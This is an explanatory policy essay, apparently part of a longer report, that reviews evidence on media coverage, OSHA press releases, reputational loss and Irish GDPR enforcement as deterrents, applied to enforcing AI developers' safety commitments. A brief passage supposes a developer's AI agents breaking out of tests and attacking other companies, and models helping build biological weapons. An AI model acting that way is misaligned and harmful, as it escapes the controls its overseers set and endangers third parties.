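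The best direct evidence comes from Russia. Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied companies there that violated their shareholders' rights between 1999 and 2002. An investment fund, Hermitage, lobbied American and British newspapers to write about such violations. The lobbying increased coverage, and coverage made the companies more likely to reverse the violations, apparently partly by damaging their reputation abroad and partly by forcing regulators to act.

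Serious violations attract more coverage and are more likely to be reversed, so simply comparing violations with more and less coverage would exaggerate the effect of coverage. The researchers therefore used the shares that Hermitage already owned at the start of the period, because the fund had more reason to publicise violations at those companies, however serious they were. But Hermitage could also have complained directly to regulators about those companies, and its complaints might have worked without the newspapers. The study also measured reversals rather than fines, and Russian regulators who worried about foreign investors may not behave like an American attorney general.

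There is some evidence that media coverage influences regulators, but much less than there is on political ties. Isolating the effect of coverage in AI enforcement would require an incident that stayed off the front pages only because a larger story broke that day.

### Publicity that makes companies comply

The evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour is considerably stronger. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied OSHA's press releases about serious violators, which described the violations and the fine and went to local newspapers and trade publications. For example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 on 16 April 2009, and the local paper reported it the same day.

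From May 2009, an internal rule told OSHA's regional offices to issue a press release whenever a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The rule made it possible to study the effect of publicity by comparing workplaces just above and below the cutoff. A workplace fined $39,000 is much like one fined $41,000, but the second was far more likely to appear in the newspaper. Comparing all publicized workplaces with the rest would reveal little, because the worst violators got the press releases. Employers couldn't easily keep their fines just below the cutoff because OSHA never announced it, and Johnson's 2017 draft found no sign that fines bunched there.

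Johnson then looked at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. OSHA often inspects a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, and publicity might change how often those occur. He therefore also checked inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and got nearly the same result.

Offices didn't follow the rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, and nearby workplaces then had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection on average. If the press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release is

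0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Workplaces near a site just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a drop of about 73%.

Several checks in the draft support a causal interpretation. The effect disappeared when Johnson tested false cutoffs at other amounts. Before 2009, only two regions used the $40,000 rule, and fines above that amount improved compliance nearby in those regions but not elsewhere. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at any distance, which makes sense if managers learn from trade publications and competitors. Serious accidents also became less common. Over the next three years, groups of workplaces near a site fined above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or several hospitalisations, although this estimate is less certain because such inspections are rare.

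An ordinary OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the same site by 28% to 48%, according to earlier research that Johnson cites. His draft concluded that one press release deterred as many violations as at least 40 inspections, and the published paper raised this to 210. The draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, whereas Johnson's 2022 slides show improvements up to 50 kilometres away. The larger figure therefore depends on how far the effect spreads, and the 73% drop applies only to the nearest workplaces.

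Violations that OSHA's press releases didn't describe fell at least as much as those they did. This suggests that managers feared other people's reactions more than OSHA's, because managers who used the releases as a guide to what inspectors were looking for would mainly have fixed the problems described. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. Publicity apparently needs an audience that can punish a company, and customers can do this too. Duke University reports that Starbucks dropped a flavourings supplier a week after an OSHA release about the supplier's safety violations.

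Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, found that after a local paper closed, violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. If both figures apply to totals, the average penalty per violation rose by about 14%, which suggests that violations became more serious rather than much more common. The researchers rule out local economic conditions, the general level of fraud in the area and changes at the companies as explanations.

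A struggling town may lose its newspaper and its careful managers at the same time, so evidence from another kind of closure is useful. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* examines the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2009 closure of its Boston bureau and finds a similar result. Local companies became more likely to misstate their accounts afterwards, mainly through serious irregularities.

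Regulators recorded slightly more violations after these newspapers closed, although they should have recorded fewer if they relied mostly on newspapers to find them. Either companies' behaviour worsened by more than enough to offset the lost tips, or regulators never depended much on local reporters. Using penalties to measure how strict regulators are would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that they become stricter when local newspapers close.

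One more news story probably affects frontier developers less than it affected the workplaces Johnson studied. Managers learned from OSHA's releases that the local paper might name them, whereas every large AI developer already knows that its failures make international news. But many violations of a safety framework would go largely unnoticed without an official announcement. Publishing a short notice whenever a developer missed a promised test would take an attorney general very little work, and rivals in the same small industry would certainly read it.

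### Fines and lost reputation

Economists estimate what bad publicity costs a company by measuring the fall in its share price. Suppose a company worth £1 billion loses 2.5% of its value, or £25 million, on the day its misconduct is announced, while similar companies' shares don't move. If the fine and any compensation come to £2.5 million, investors must expect another £22.5 million in losses from other causes, such as departing customers or more expensive loans. Researchers call this remainder, here nine times the fine and compensation combined, the reputational loss.

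John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found almost exactly that ratio in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), a study of companies penalised by the UK's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange. These two bodies announced a case only after imposing the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine at the same time, which made Britain well suited to the method. In the United States the news often leaks out over months, as it did with Facebook, whose shares rose when reports of its $5 billion settlement appeared in 2019.

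Companies lost reputation when they had harmed their own customers or investors, but not when they had harmed third parties, a difference the average doesn't show. This makes commercial sense, because customers will leave a bank when they learn that it cheats its clients, but may see no reason to leave one that broke a rule protecting strangers.

American studies show the same difference. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that faced enforcement for misleading investors about their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For environmental violations, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies' market value fell by about the amount of the legal penalties. Polluters mostly harm people who don't buy from them, and investors evidently expected little loss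 beyond those penalties.

Breaking some safety commitments may hurt a developer's reputation more than breaking others. A business that uses a developer's agents has good reason to leave if those agents have broken out of tests and attacked other companies. But the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon falls mainly on people who aren't customers, so a developer that skipped its bioweapons tests might suffer little damage to its reputation. Officials' penalties matter most in cases like this.

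Even a large reputational loss might not be enough to deter violations. The developer in the earlier example saves $3.8 million by skipping an outside evaluation and risks a $1 million fine. If getting caught would also cost it nine times the fine in lost reputation, it would lose $10 million in total, and skipping the evaluation would still pay unless the chance of being caught were above 38%. The multiple of nine may not apply to AI developers, because British fines were fairly small in those years and the value of a company's reputation doesn't depend on the maximum fine a legislature sets. If the maximum were lower, the loss from the same scandal would be a larger multiple of the fine.

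### Europe's data protection law and Ireland

European privacy law provides a test of another kind of closeness, between a regulator and companies that its country depends on. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters. That country is Ireland for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X, and Luxembourg for Amazon.

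Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed more in GDPR fines than any other regulator in Europe, even though Ireland has a reason to be lenient. A handful of mostly American multinationals pay about half of its corporation tax, and it has spent decades attracting them. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines across Europe by January 2026, of which Ireland imposed roughly €4 billion, or 57%. Spain has issued far more individual fines than Ireland, but most of them were small.

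| Company | Regulator | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland | 2023 | €1.2 billion |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | 2021 | €746 million |
| TikTok | Ireland | 2025 | €530 million |
| Meta (Instagram) | Ireland | 2022 | €405 million |
| LinkedIn | Ireland | 2024 | €310 million |
| Uber | Netherlands | 2024 | €290 million |
| Meta (WhatsApp) | Ireland | 2021 | €225 million |

These totals don't show whether Ireland's regulator is strict. It supervises most of the largest companies, and fines rise with turnover, so even a lenient regulator there could have the highest total. Nobody has measured how many violations there were. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that Ireland had sent its European counterparts draft decisions in only 4 of 164 major cases, leaving 98% unresolved. The regulator disputed this way of counting and has said investigations must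 be thorough enough to survive in court.

The GDPR's procedure provides better evidence, because it produces two opinions on the same violation. The host country's regulator writes a draft decision and shows it to the others. If they object and can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national regulators, decides the disputed points. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. After the Board told it to reconsider, the fine was €225 million, 4.5 to 7.5 times as much. In the case that led to Meta's record fine, Ireland had proposed no fine. It wanted to order Meta to suspend transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, and thought adding a fine would be disproportionate.

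Since the facts and the company are the same, differences in seriousness can't explain these gaps. But the Board votes only on drafts that another regulator disputes, so the gaps overstate how lenient Ireland is on average. Other countries' regulators may also be too harsh, since their countries lose no jobs if a company leaves Ireland. And a ban on transferring data could have hurt Meta more than the €1.2 billion fine, which was only about 1% of its 2022 revenue.

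Other parts of Ireland's record count against it. When the Board ordered the Irish regulator to investigate Meta's use of data more widely, the regulator asked the EU's General Court to annul the orders, and lost in January 2025. Later that year the government appointed a former public policy manager at Facebook and WhatsApp as one of three data protection commissioners. Neither event proves favouritism, since a regulator may sincerely object to others directing its investigations, and experience inside a company can help an official question it. But they show why critics still distrust decisions that look reasonable individually.

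In 2025 the EU adopted rules to reduce the delays. They set deadlines of 12 to 15 months for most cross-border investigations and will apply from April 2027. The deadlines prevent a regulator from protecting a company by never finishing its case, but the regulator can still protect the company by proposing a small fine.

The European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, so a developer can't get a friendlier regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters. But this also means that no second regulator has to agree if the Commission asks a developer for less than it could. Under the GDPR, other regulators can see a lenient draft decision and overrule it, which is how outsiders learned what Ireland had first proposed for WhatsApp.
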